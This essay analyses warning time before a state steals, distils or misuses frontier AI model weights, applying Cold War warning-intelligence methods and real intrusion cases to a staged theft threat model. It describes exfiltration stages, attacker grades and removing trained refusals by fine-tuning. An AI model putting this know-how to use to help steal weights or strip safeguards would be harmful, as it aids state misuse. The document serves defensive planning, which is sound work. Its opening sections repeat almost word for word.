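# Warning time before a state steals or misuses frontier AI model weights

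## What does "warning time" mean when a state wants a model's weights?

Warning time is the interval between the first warning credible enough to act on and the event it warns of. The idea comes from military intelligence, where a defender wants to know how many days remain to prepare for an attack. It also applies to frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A state that cannot build such a model, or does not want to wait until it can, may try to take one from the company that has it. The company and its own government would like to know how long such an attempt could go unnoticed, and how much time they would have left once someone noticed it.

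The main target is the file that holds the model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting weights rather than code or training data because the weights are the product of all the expensive inputs. Rebuilding a model from nothing would require the computing power, the data and the developer's improvements to the algorithms. Someone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, and needs only computers to run it on and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the weights may partly reveal.

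Stealing a model's weights is attractive because training a model costs so much more than running it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to run a model on a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for running it on more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for an older generation of models.

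### What a thief has that a customer lacks

A paying customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, usually through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), but never has access to the weights. The developer can log the requests, look for dangerous ones and close the customer's account. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests.

Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained in an interview why neither protection survives a theft (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The developer monitors use through its own interface, which a thief running the model independently doesn't need. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model a little further, a process called fine-tuning, until it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy.

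Rodriguez objected to Nevo that a stolen model might lose its value because the next generation soon surpasses it. Nevo answered that this depends on the purpose of the theft. For a state that wants to catch up economically, the model does lose value over time, though Nevo thought the theft might still put the state years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A state or group that wants to do one terrible thing with the model doesn't care that the company has a better one a few months later. Nevo, who also works on biological risks, was most worried about this second kind of use. I would add that warning time before a terrible act can be measured to the date of the act, whereas an economic advantage builds up over years and has no obvious date to measure to.

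## What does "warning time" mean when a state wants a model's weights?

Warning time is the interval between the first warning credible enough to act on and the event it warns of. The idea comes from military intelligence, where the event is an attack and the defender wants to know how many days remain to prepare. The same question arises for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, because a state that cannot build one, or does not want to wait until it can, may try to steal one from the company that has it. The company and its government would want to know how long an attempt could go unnoticed and how much time they would have to act once it was noticed.

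The main target is the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. Whoever holds this file can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting weights rather than code or training data because the weights are the product of everything expensive in developing a model. Rebuilding a model from nothing would require the computing power, the data and the developer's improvements to the algorithms, whereas someone with the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training), which the weights may partly reveal.

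Stealing a model's weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent for running a model on a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for running it on more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures describe an older generation of models.

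### What a thief has that a customer lacks

A paying customer uses the model without access to its weights. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, usually through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). The developer can log the requests, look for dangerous ones and close the customer's account. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests.

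Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, explained in an interview why neither protection survives a theft (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The developer monitors use through its own interface, but a thief can run the model without that interface, and the developer can't take the copy back. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further.

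Rodriguez objected that a stolen model might lose its value because the next generation soon surpasses it. Nevo answered that this depends on the thief's purpose. For a state that wants to catch up economically, the model does lose value over time, although he thought the theft might still put the state years ahead of where it would otherwise be. A group that wants to do something terrible with the model doesn't care that the company has a better one a few months later, and this use worried him most. The purpose also affects what there is to warn of, because an economic advantage, unlike a terrible act, builds up over years with no obvious date to count towards.

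### Theft, distillation and misuse

Theft here means copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission. Security specialists call the last step, moving the stolen data out, exfiltration. But a state can also gain access to a model's abilities without having the weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The state, or a company under its protection, sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This gives it some of the original model's abilities without the weights. RAND counted distillation among its 38 ways of attacking a model's weights because its scope included mimicry. In 2024 its experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding that way, though RAND noted that this could change very rapidly. By September 2026, US security agencies were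 accusing China-based AI companies of distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

Misuse means that the state uses ordinary access to a model the developer still hosts to do something harmful. The state receives the model's outputs but not its weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools to assist in cyber operations.

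A single estimate of warning time can't cover theft, distillation and misuse, because the evidence appears in different places and the developer keeps different amounts of control. Signs of a theft appear inside the company's own network or in intelligence about the state planning it, while signs of distillation and misuse appear in customer traffic, mixed in with legitimate requests. A developer that discovers misuse can cut off the account and prevent the next harmful request. If it discovers distillation, it can stop the collection but can't recover the answers already collected. After a completed theft, it has no control over the copy and has to turn to protecting whatever the copy might be used against.

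### One timeline and three intervals

Suppose a state decides on day 0 to steal a particular model. It chooses its people and studies the developer until day 120, when it first gains access to the developer's systems. It then works its way towards the weights, begins copying them on day 300 and finishes on day 310. The developer discovers all this on day 340. On day 400 the state uses the model for the first time. The dates are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

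Someone might discover the operation at any point on this timeline, or never. An intelligence service might learn of the plan on day 60, or the company's security team might catch the intruders on day 150.

Detection lag is the time between the start of an activity and the defender's discovery of it. In the example, the developer found the intruders 220 days after they got in and 40 days after they began copying. The first number is the detection lag for the intrusion and the second is the lag for the copying, so a detection lag means little unless the reader knows which activity it measures.

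Warning time looks forward from the same moment:

*warning time = date of the event − date of the first credible warning*

The theft was complete on day 310, and the developer discovered it on day 340. The warning time for the theft was therefore 310 − 340 = −30 days, which means the developer had no warning. The stolen model was first used on day 400, so the warning time for that use was 400 − 340 = 60 days.

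When the first credible warning is the discovery of the intrusion, warning time equals the time the campaign takes to reach the event minus the detection lag, with both measured from the same day. The state needed 190 days from first access to the end of the copying, and the detection lag was 220 days, so the warning time is again −30 days. A defender can therefore gain warning time by detecting the intrusion sooner or by making the campaign take longer. Intelligence about the preparations can also add warning time because it can arrive before the intrusion begins. A credible report on day 60 would have given 250 days' warning of the completed theft.

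Not all of that time is available for use. Usable warning is warning time minus the time needed to decide and to act:

*usable warning = warning time − (time to decide + time to act)*

Suppose the warning comes 60 days before the stolen model is first used. The developer and its government take 10 days to establish what happened and agree on a response. The response, which might be repairing the systems that the model could help to attack, takes another 35 days. That leaves 15 days of usable warning. If the repairs take 60 days, usable warning falls to −10 days, meaning the model is in use 10 days before the repairs are finished.

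The 60 days of warning also depend on the thief in the example waiting 90 days before running the model. Running it takes little beyond computers and the architecture, so a prepared state might start within days of receiving the last of the weights. Discovery on day 340 would then give no warning of first use either. It may still give warning of a later and more serious use, such as an attack that takes months to plan with the model's help, so warning time has to be calculated separately for each event.

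The phrase "credible enough to act on" is the weak point in these definitions. Suppose an analyst at the company reports something odd on day 200 and her managers set it aside until day 340. If the evidence was good, the company had 110 days' warning of the theft and spent 140 days deciding. If the evidence was thin and looked like many false alarms that month, the warning began only on day 340. The remedy is faster decisions in the first case and better evidence in the second. After a theft it is hard to tell which case applied, because everyone now knows what the odd sign meant.

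The same calculation applies to distillation, except that the loss is gradual. Suppose a campaign is set to collect a model's answers at a steady rate for 60 days, and the developer notices on day 20 and needs 5 days to block it. The developer has 40 days' warning before the collection would be complete, 35 of them usable, and the collector still gets 25 days' worth of answers, about 42 percent of the planned total. That share of the answers may not yield the same share of the model's ability. For misuse of a hosted model, the event is a particular harmful act, and the developer can sometimes respond very quickly because it controls the machine. The usable warning then depends largely on whether the model's answer leads to harm at once or the people who asked for it must do further work first.

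### RAND's grades of attacker and levels of protection

How long the timeline runs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attacks on AI companies into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection required against the attacker of the same number. RAND describes each grade by the largest effort that belongs in it:

| Grade | Typical attacker | Staff | Duration | Budget | Protection required |
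|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and more access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
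| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The grades describe operations, so a state doesn't have one fixed grade. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. Nevo compared the two to a country's army and its special operations units. So whether a theft of weights would be OC4 or OC5 depends on how badly the state wants the model, and outsiders can only guess at that.

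The duration column gives RAND's figure for the time a team spends on the whole operation, including preparation, so it doesn't show how long intruders are in a network. An OC4 team might spend eleven months preparing and one month inside the company, which would leave the developer very little time to notice the intrusion, or it might spend one month preparing and eleven inside. The invented campaign above, which took 310 days from decision to completed theft, 190 of them inside the network, would fit within OC4.

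The rows for OC4 and OC5 also rest on the weakest evidence. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who agreed far more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. Nevo told Rodriguez that some experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable state, while others thought nothing physically possible would. He thought the evidence clearly ruled out the first view. He found the second somewhat overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

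RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest security level whose matching attacker could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against, and counted an attack as feasible if experts put its chance of success above 20 percent. An SL3 company may therefore lack a specific defence against an attack that an OC3 group would manage one time in six. RAND also says the levels are not meant as a standard. Still, they give a rough idea of where a developer has to rely on warning, because a company at SL3 has no good reason to expect its defences alone to hold against an OC4 operation. OpenAI and Anthropic were in roughly that position in December 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Reuters could not verify the report.

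### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. People sometimes cite two earlier leaks as counterexamples, though neither required a state to break in. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, and in 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral uploaded one of Mistral's models. Nevo did not consider either leak much of a security failure, because Meta had been giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, and Mistral, according to its chief executive, had distributed its model quite openly to clients.

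The closest to a confirmed case since then is the October 2026 breach of Fireworks AI, which helps developers run and adapt open models. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruders reached unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. They were a financially motivated criminal group, mainly after credentials that would let them resell access to AI models, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Neither account mentions a frontier developer's model or a state. Still, the case suggests that a company can detect an intrusion much sooner than it learns what was taken. Fireworks detected the second and more damaging intrusion on 24 October, within about a day of its start, but did not give public notice that weights were among the exposed data until 9 November, 16 days later.

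As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have confirmed that a state has stolen frontier model weights. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (attackers who get into a network and work to stay there unnoticed) go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft in 2025 that took years to discover would still be hidden. Without confirmed cases, any estimate of how long a weight theft usually goes undetected has to come from state intrusions into other kinds of target.

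## How did military analysts estimate warning time, and how well did it work?

American intelligence analysts spent much of the Cold War estimating the warning time for an attack that had never happened. They wanted to know how much notice NATO, the Western military alliance, would get if the Warsaw Pact, the alliance of the Soviet Union and six East European states, prepared to invade Western Europe. They had no past invasions of that kind to average, so they reasoned from what an army has to do before it can attack. The method has four steps:

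1. List what the enemy must do before attacking, such as calling up reservists, moving divisions to the border and setting up a wartime command network.
2. Estimate how long the preparations take as a whole. Tasks that can run side by side don't add to the total.
3. Judge when the preparations become visible and how long analysts need to recognise and report them. Preparation time minus this delay is the warning time.
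4. Subtract the time the defender needs to decide and to act. What remains is usable warning.

### Four ways to attack NATO

The Director of Central Intelligence's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978) is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies. It covers four possible attacks in Central Europe that differ mainly in size, measured in fronts (Soviet wartime formations of several armies).

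The analysts estimated that an attack with two fronts, about 40 divisions, would take at least about four days to prepare. They were confident that they could recognise the move to full readiness and tell national leaders within one day, leaving three days of warning. A three-front attack would take about eight days to prepare, giving about seven days of warning. A five-front attack would take about two weeks to prepare and might take a day or two to recognise, leaving about 12 days of warning.

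The fourth possibility was a "standing start", in which 10 to 15 Soviet divisions would attack from their peacetime positions in less than 24 hours. The analysts saw virtually no chance that the Soviet Union would try this, because the attackers would have incomplete supply lines, no proper command network and no protection against a war that turned nuclear. Western intelligence would report the movement within hours, but given this doubt, the analysts might still be arguing about the reports when the fighting began.

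The analysts allowed only a day for detection because the preparations would be so large. In eight days the Pact would have had to mobilise some 600,000 men, bring about 30 divisions up to strength and move 56 into position. The analysts expected Soviet deception but still thought they could recognise the overall pattern quickly. Soviet interference with American satellites would itself be a strong warning. The analysts worried more about a build-up spread over months, since the early steps would look like routine improvements or exercises. Even then, they expected to detect the final move to full readiness within a day.

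These figures stop at the third step of the method, because the analysts left the decision to the politicians. A 1974 Soviet assessment cited by the Director of Central Intelligence allows a rough version of the fourth. Soviet planners thought NATO could deploy its first ground units for combat in one and a half to two days and fly in two divisions from the United States in three. If NATO had three days' warning of a two-front attack and spent one of them deciding, its first units would be in place just in time and the American divisions would arrive a day late. The US analysts thought Soviet planners sometimes exaggerated NATO's abilities, so the real margin may have been smaller.

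The agencies also disagreed about which attack to expect, though they were working from the same data. US Army intelligence thought the Pact would most likely strike after four to eight days, while it still had surprise and the best ratio of forces. All the other agencies expected it to prepare for at least eight days, because Soviet doctrine put superior force ahead of surprise.

### Why the estimates grew from days to weeks

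The Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984) repeated the exercise six years later. By then several studies had improved the agencies' knowledge of how ready the Pact's forces were. For each attack, the analysts gave a minimum preparation time and a "more realistic" one that allowed for breakdowns, bad weather and human error.

| Attack | Preparation, 1978 | Warning, 1978 | Minimum preparation, 1984 | More realistic preparation, 1984 | Warning, 1984 |
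|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | Under 24 hours | Perhaps no firm judgement in time | About 24 hours, for a few divisions | Not given | Perhaps no firm judgement in time |
| Two fronts | About 4 days | 3 days or more | 5 to 6 days | 7 to 10 days | 4 days or more |
| Three fronts | About 8 days | 7 days or more | 8 to 9 days | 10 to 12 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | About 2 weeks | About 12 days | 15 days | Up to 3 weeks | 13 days or more |

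The 1984 warning figures are still based on the minimum preparation times. If the Pact had needed the more realistic 7 to 10 days to prepare a two-front attack, and analysts had recognised the preparations within a day, NATO would have had 6 to 9 days of warning.

The analysts also admitted a "troubling inconsistency" in their earlier work. They had always said that war would come only after a serious crisis, during which the Pact would raise the readiness of its forces. Yet they had calculated warning time as if the Pact would start from normal peacetime readiness and rush its preparations. In a real crisis, the last preparations would take less time than the table suggests, though NATO would already have received several earlier, vaguer warnings.

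In 1989 the estimate rose to more than a month. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Unable to Launch Quick Attack, Secret U.S. Study Finds* reported that a classified study for the US secretary of defense estimated 33 to 44 days of warning in the most likely circumstances for a Soviet attack, and as much as six months in some cases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed on the estimate. They now considered the standing start and an attack after two weeks' mobilisation outdated. The agencies had finished the study before that year's upheaval in Eastern Europe, so the upheaval can't explain the change.

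The newspaper does not explain how analysts reached the figure of 33 to 44 days, but the 1984 estimate suggests one way. Its preparation times excluded training for newly mobilised troops. Training the weakest units to a minimum standard would have extended preparation to about 30 days, and adding the time to move them brings the total close to 33. In 1989 the agencies were also estimating warning of the most likely attack, which may be much slower than the fastest possible one. The increase from three days to 33 is therefore poor evidence that the Soviet army had become slower, because much of it could come from a change in what analysts assumed the Soviet Union would want to do before attacking.

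The 1989 study also concluded that the Pact had for several years been incapable of a quick, massive attack. If so, NATO had spent part of the decade preparing for an attack that the Pact couldn't carry out, and no event in that time had revealed this.

### What the smaller crises showed

No one ever tested the estimates against the attack they described. In 1984 the Director of Central Intelligence acknowledged that US intelligence had never seen the Warsaw Pact prepare for war on the scale of a conflict with NATO. The analysts based their confidence on Pact exercises and smaller Soviet operations.

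Two of these operations illustrate how the warnings worked. Before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the agencies issued formal alerts on 14 September and 19 December suggesting that the Soviet Union might be willing to intervene. A third, on 25 December, reported that the invasion had probably begun. The warning time was 102 days if the September alert was credible enough to act on, and six days otherwise. During the Polish crisis, the agencies issued four alerts in 1980 and a last one in April 1981, but the Soviet Union never invaded.

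In both crises the analysts could see that Soviet forces were getting ready, but they never said unequivocally that the Soviet Union would use them. The alerts about Poland weren't necessarily wrong, since Soviet leaders may have prepared an invasion and then decided against it. The analysts wrote that their system "trades certainty for time", meaning that it gave leaders early but uncertain warnings so that they could act while easy responses were still available.

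### Indicator lists

Cynthia Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in warning for most of that time. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the unclassified edition of a textbook she wrote in the early 1970s, describes the first step of the method. From about 1948, analysts kept lists of indicators, which are steps an enemy should or might take before a war. Grabo distinguished these from indications, which are evidence that a step is happening. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one district have received their call-up papers is an indication.

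Analysts drew the entries on these lists from general military logic, the enemy's own doctrine and what that enemy had done in recent crises. Grabo especially valued evidence from recent crises, preferably ones that had ended in the use of force, because then nobody could doubt that the preparations had been real. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 led to several improvements in the lists covering the Warsaw Pact.

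She had modest expectations of the lists. Ticking off items on a list had never produced a warning. Even a major mobilisation might involve only a small fraction of the entries, and the best collection system would detect only some of those. She thought the most useful part might be writing a list, because it required analysts to find out in detail how an enemy would go about starting a war.

Analysts had once sorted the entries on their lists of warning signs into long-range, intermediate and short-range, which would have let them roughly estimate the time left. They mostly gave this up because real crises didn't follow the order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had it taken back. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations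 in a few days.

Grabo argued that an extraordinary build-up of force is often the best single evidence of what a state intends, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. This helps analysts who, like those in 1984, can see preparations but have to guess at intentions. However, preparations are good evidence of intent only if they are expensive and unusual.

### Why the timing is the weakest part

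Grabo argued in *Strategic Warning* that the evidence often gets worse as an attack gets closer. The most visible preparations are the big movements of troops and supplies, which may be finished weeks or months before the attack. The remaining steps, such as staff meetings, the issue of ammunition and the final order, are small and easy to hide, so the last days can look like a lull.

In 1945, the Japanese army in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months. It correctly judged that they would attack and that they would be ready at any time after 1 August, but it had no immediate warning when they attacked on the night of 8 August.

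An enemy that is ready to attack may still wait. Grabo cited a study of 162 planned attacks in which about 44 percent started late, 5 percent started early and 51 percent started on the planned day. Bad weather and administrative problems caused most of the delays. A warning that correctly reports the planned date can therefore turn out wrong, and the source gets the blame. Hitler is said to have postponed Germany's attack in the west 29 times before it began in May 1940. Hans Oster, a German intelligence officer, told the Dutch about nearly every date, including the final one. By then they had heard so many dates that they didn't put their forces on alert.

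Analysts can also lose interest in a threat while it is still growing. By 1 August 1968 the forces for the invasion of Czechoslovakia were largely in place, and US intelligence gave its firmest judgement that they were ready. Then the Soviet Union reached a political agreement with the Czechoslovak government, and US assessments began to emphasize the danger less, although more troops were still arriving in Poland. The invasion began on the night of 20 August. Grabo thought the analysts had been waiting for a final, unmistakable piece of evidence when they already had enough to judge an invasion a serious danger.

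She used cases like these to rank the questions an analyst might answer by how reliably they can be answered. Analysts have a good chance of telling whether an enemy is preparing to attack. They can often tell whether the preparations are complete, though with less confidence, and they are less sure still about when the preparations will be complete. They are worst at telling when the attack will come. Warning time is counted back from the attack, so a single figure for it depends on the least reliable of these four judgements and does not show how uncertain that judgement is. Analysts who estimated warning time for NATO partly avoided this problem by calculating the earliest day the Pact could attack instead of predicting the day it would.

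### Pearl Harbor, 1973 and the unmistakable sign

In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues that American military planners still expect the kind of evidence that Grabo told them not to wait for. Planners distinguish ambiguous warning, which is evidence of preparations that might have some other explanation, from unambiguous warning, which is supposed to come in the last days, when everyone can see that war is about to begin. Copple watched a group of US officers try to define unambiguous warning for a war plan. They argued for more than 90 minutes and ended further apart than they had started.

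The American commanders at Pearl Harbor had many ambiguous warnings in 1941. On 27 November, ten days before the attack, the US Navy warned that Japanese forces might make a sudden move in any direction. Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes. Japan's aircraft carriers had stopped using their radios, which a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii took to mean they were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, army radar on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft, but the duty officer assumed they were American bombers. Copple blames the two commanders in Hawaii because they waited for clearer evidence.

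I find this a little hard on them. Most of these signs pointed to war with Japan somewhere, and Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on Malaya. Only the radar contact pointed to Oahu that morning, and it left only an hour to respond. But an admiral had warned the year before that Japan would probably begin with an air strike on Pearl Harbor, and a commander who took that seriously could have strengthened the island's defences without knowing the date.

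The 1973 war between Egypt and Israel supports Copple's argument better, because Israel had planned around a definite amount of warning. It relied on reservists and assumed that visible Egyptian preparations would give it 48 hours to call them up. But Egypt had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts were used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising reservists for that year's exercise, and on 4 October it seemed to be sending 20,000 of them home. Israel's senior commanders realised only on 5 October that this was not an exercise. They began a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day Egypt attacked. Even if they had started calling up reservists as soon as they realised, they would not have had the 48 hours they needed.

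Israeli analysts had also made a mistake in the first step of the method, when they listed as necessary something Egypt could do without. They believed that Egypt would not go to war without long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack. They therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign, which Egypt's doctrine called for at the start of a war. Egypt had decided that Israel's air defences would inflict too many losses in such a campaign, and sent its ground forces across the canal first.

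Copple concludes that military plans should start from ambiguous warning, based on how ready the enemy is to begin a war. American and British intelligence warned their governments three months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the invasion still surprised Germany and France, which had not believed that Vladimir Putin was serious.

Acting on every ambiguous warning can do harm. In 1984 the Director of Central Intelligence gave two reasons why leaders resist early warnings: an enemy may mistake precautions for hostile acts and respond in kind, and mobilising for a war that never comes is a heavy economic and political burden. Both of Copple's main cases ended in an attack, so they can't show how often similar signs came to nothing, which may be quite often. Grabo noted that in the year before North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, US intelligence received about one report a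 month that an attack was coming on a particular date. It gave the June report no more credit than the others, and she saw no reason why it should have. I think the sensible compromise is to take precautions that are easy to take and reverse on weak evidence, and keep more disruptive ones for stronger evidence, though that evidence may never arrive.

### Does the method work for a stolen file?

A theft of model weights also has necessary steps. The thieves have to find a way into the developer's systems, reach the weights and copy them out. But the military estimates depended on several features of an invasion that a theft doesn't share.

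The first difference is scale. A three-front attack required hundreds of thousands of extra soldiers, and analysts could see the change from peacetime routine. A theft of weights could be one of the many standard operations that RAND thinks a leading cyber power can run each year. The staff are already at work, so the state has little to mobilise. Analysts would also lack Grabo's best evidence of intent, because they can't infer a plan to steal one company's model from the existence of a large hacking service.

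An invader also has to choose between surprise and strength. The US analysts dismissed a standing start in Central Europe because the attackers would have been too weak to win the war that followed. A thief doesn't face that choice and would prefer a standing start, because a stolen copy runs equally well whether a small team or a large one took it. If the state already has access to the company from an earlier operation, it may be able to begin close to the weights.

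In the NATO estimates, recognizing the preparations took a day or two however long they lasted, so each extra day of preparation gave an extra day of warning. Intruders in a computer network may take longer because they are moving slowly to avoid notice, so the extra time may not add any warning. The invented campaign in the previous section lasted far longer than any of the Pact's preparations, but the developer discovered the intruders too late to have any warning of the theft. The detection lag is the hard number to estimate for a theft, as the preparation time was for an invasion.

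A theft is also easier to repeat than an invasion, since even a failed invasion starts a war. Intruders whom a company throws out can try again the next month, perhaps by another route, and the company may not recognize them. This makes the problem of false alarms worse. If an expected theft doesn't seem to happen, the warning may have been wrong, or the thieves may have given up, been delayed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

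The last possibility exists because copying a file leaves the original in place. The Japanese army in Manchuria failed to predict the date of the Soviet attack but knew at once when it came, whereas a developer can have its weights stolen without noticing. Analysts of weight theft therefore lack what Grabo considered the best material for an indicator list, a record of what the enemy did before an operation that certainly took place. They also can't easily check whether their past estimates were accurate.

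Part of the method still works. Thieves must reach the weights before they can copy them, so a developer that catches an early step knows that later ones remain. An indicator list still helps analysts decide in advance what to look for, but its entries must come from computer networks and AI companies instead of armies. The 1973 war is a reason to be careful with such a list, because a new technique might let thieves skip a step that everyone had thought necessary.

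Grabo's ranking probably holds as well. A developer may be able to establish that a state wants its model long before anyone can say when the state will try to take it. Copple's argument becomes stronger, because a developer that waits for an unmistakable sign of theft may not see one until a copy has already been taken.

Decision time is the easiest part of the military estimate to apply to AI weights, because the defender can measure it without knowing anything about the attacker. Israel knew it needed two days to call up its reserves. An AI company can run rehearsals to measure how many hours it takes to get from an analyst's first report to someone with authority cutting off access to the weights.

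## What stages would a state campaign pass through, and how long do such campaigns stay hidden?

A staged threat model breaks a campaign into successive stages, each with its own length and its own chance of being noticed. A theft of weights would have seven:

| Stage | What it achieves | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | The state decides to take the model and assigns people and money | A foreign intelligence service |
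| Reconnaissance and recruitment | The team learns how the developer works and may recruit one of its employees | An intelligence service, or an employee whom a recruiter approaches |
| First access | Someone working for the state can use an account or machine inside the developer's systems | The developer's security team, or a supplier's |
| Spread inside the network | The intruders get from their point of entry to the weights | The developer's security team, or the company that hosts its servers |
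| Copying | The weights leave the developer's systems | The same people |
| Preparation for use | The state gets the model running and adapts it to its purpose | An intelligence service |
| Use | The state does what it wanted the model for | The people it uses the model against, or an intelligence service |

An employee who steals for a state already has initial access, and perhaps access to the weights, so the middle stages of the campaign can take almost no time.

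If the chances of someone noticing three successive stages are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the campaign gets through all of them unnoticed with probability

*(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)*

Suppose a defender has a 10 percent chance of noticing the reconnaissance, 20 percent for the first access and 40 percent for the spread. The thieves then have a 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 43 percent chance of reaching the copying stage unnoticed. These numbers are invented, and the multiplication treats the stages as independent. A company that keeps poor records of its network will tend to miss every stage, so the real chance of an unnoticed campaign is probably higher than the product.

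### How long each stage takes

Tasking, the decision to go after a particular target, may have no date. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, traces a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 back to about 2000. Google's analysts linked at least one entity connected with the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to a 2011 theft from the security firm RSA. A group that has targeted technology companies for so long hardly needs a new decision for each one, so an intelligence service watching for that decision might never detect one.

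It is also hard to measure how long reconnaissance takes, because victims can't see much of it. CISA (2024), the US cyber defence agency, reported with its partners that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that breaks into American infrastructure, studies its targets extensively before going in. But some reconnaissance continues after entry. While Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, it looked for documents about how the company managed its cloud service and login systems. Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, got into the company's email in 2023 and first looked for information about Midnight Blizzard. Intruders at an AI company would probably also have to find out from the inside where the weights are and who can reach them, which gives the company some chance of noticing them.

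An insider may start stealing without having been recruited first. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents about the company's AI hardware and software in about May 2022. Around June he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after he had stopped copying. The department's account does not show that a recruiter approached him first. If he acted on his own, a security team looking for signs of recruitment would have found none before the copying began.

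The initial access stage can last only moments. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual summary of break-ins investigated by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports that when criminals gain access and pass it on to a second group, the median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Intruders can also keep access for a long time before using it. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it thought Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's device at a smaller company before Microsoft bought that company in April 2020. The group used the engineer's account to enter Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, at least a year later. An AI company that buys a start-up could let an intruder into its network in the same way.

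Two Russian operations took very different lengths of time to spread towards their targets. By January 2019, Russia's foreign intelligence service was inside SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many US agencies used to monitor their networks. The service tested whether it could alter the software in October 2019 and inserted working malicious code in February 2020, 13 months after the earliest known access. Midnight Blizzard needed at most about seven weeks to get from its first foothold to the email of Microsoft's senior leaders. RAND's grades of attacker would not have predicted this difference, since a leading cyber power ran both operations. The intruders at SolarWinds may have had a harder job, because they had to change a product without its makers noticing.

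The length of the copying stage depends mainly on how large the weights are and how fast the thieves can move them out.

Past thieves have waited from weeks to years before using what they took. Microsoft detected Midnight Blizzard in January 2024 and said at first that it had no evidence the group had accessed source code. The group continued its campaign after being discovered, and by early March it had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of the company's source code and internal systems (Dissent, 2024, *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*, citing a Microsoft statement). Ding finished copying in April 2023 and left the documents in a personal online account until December, when he downloaded them to his own computer.

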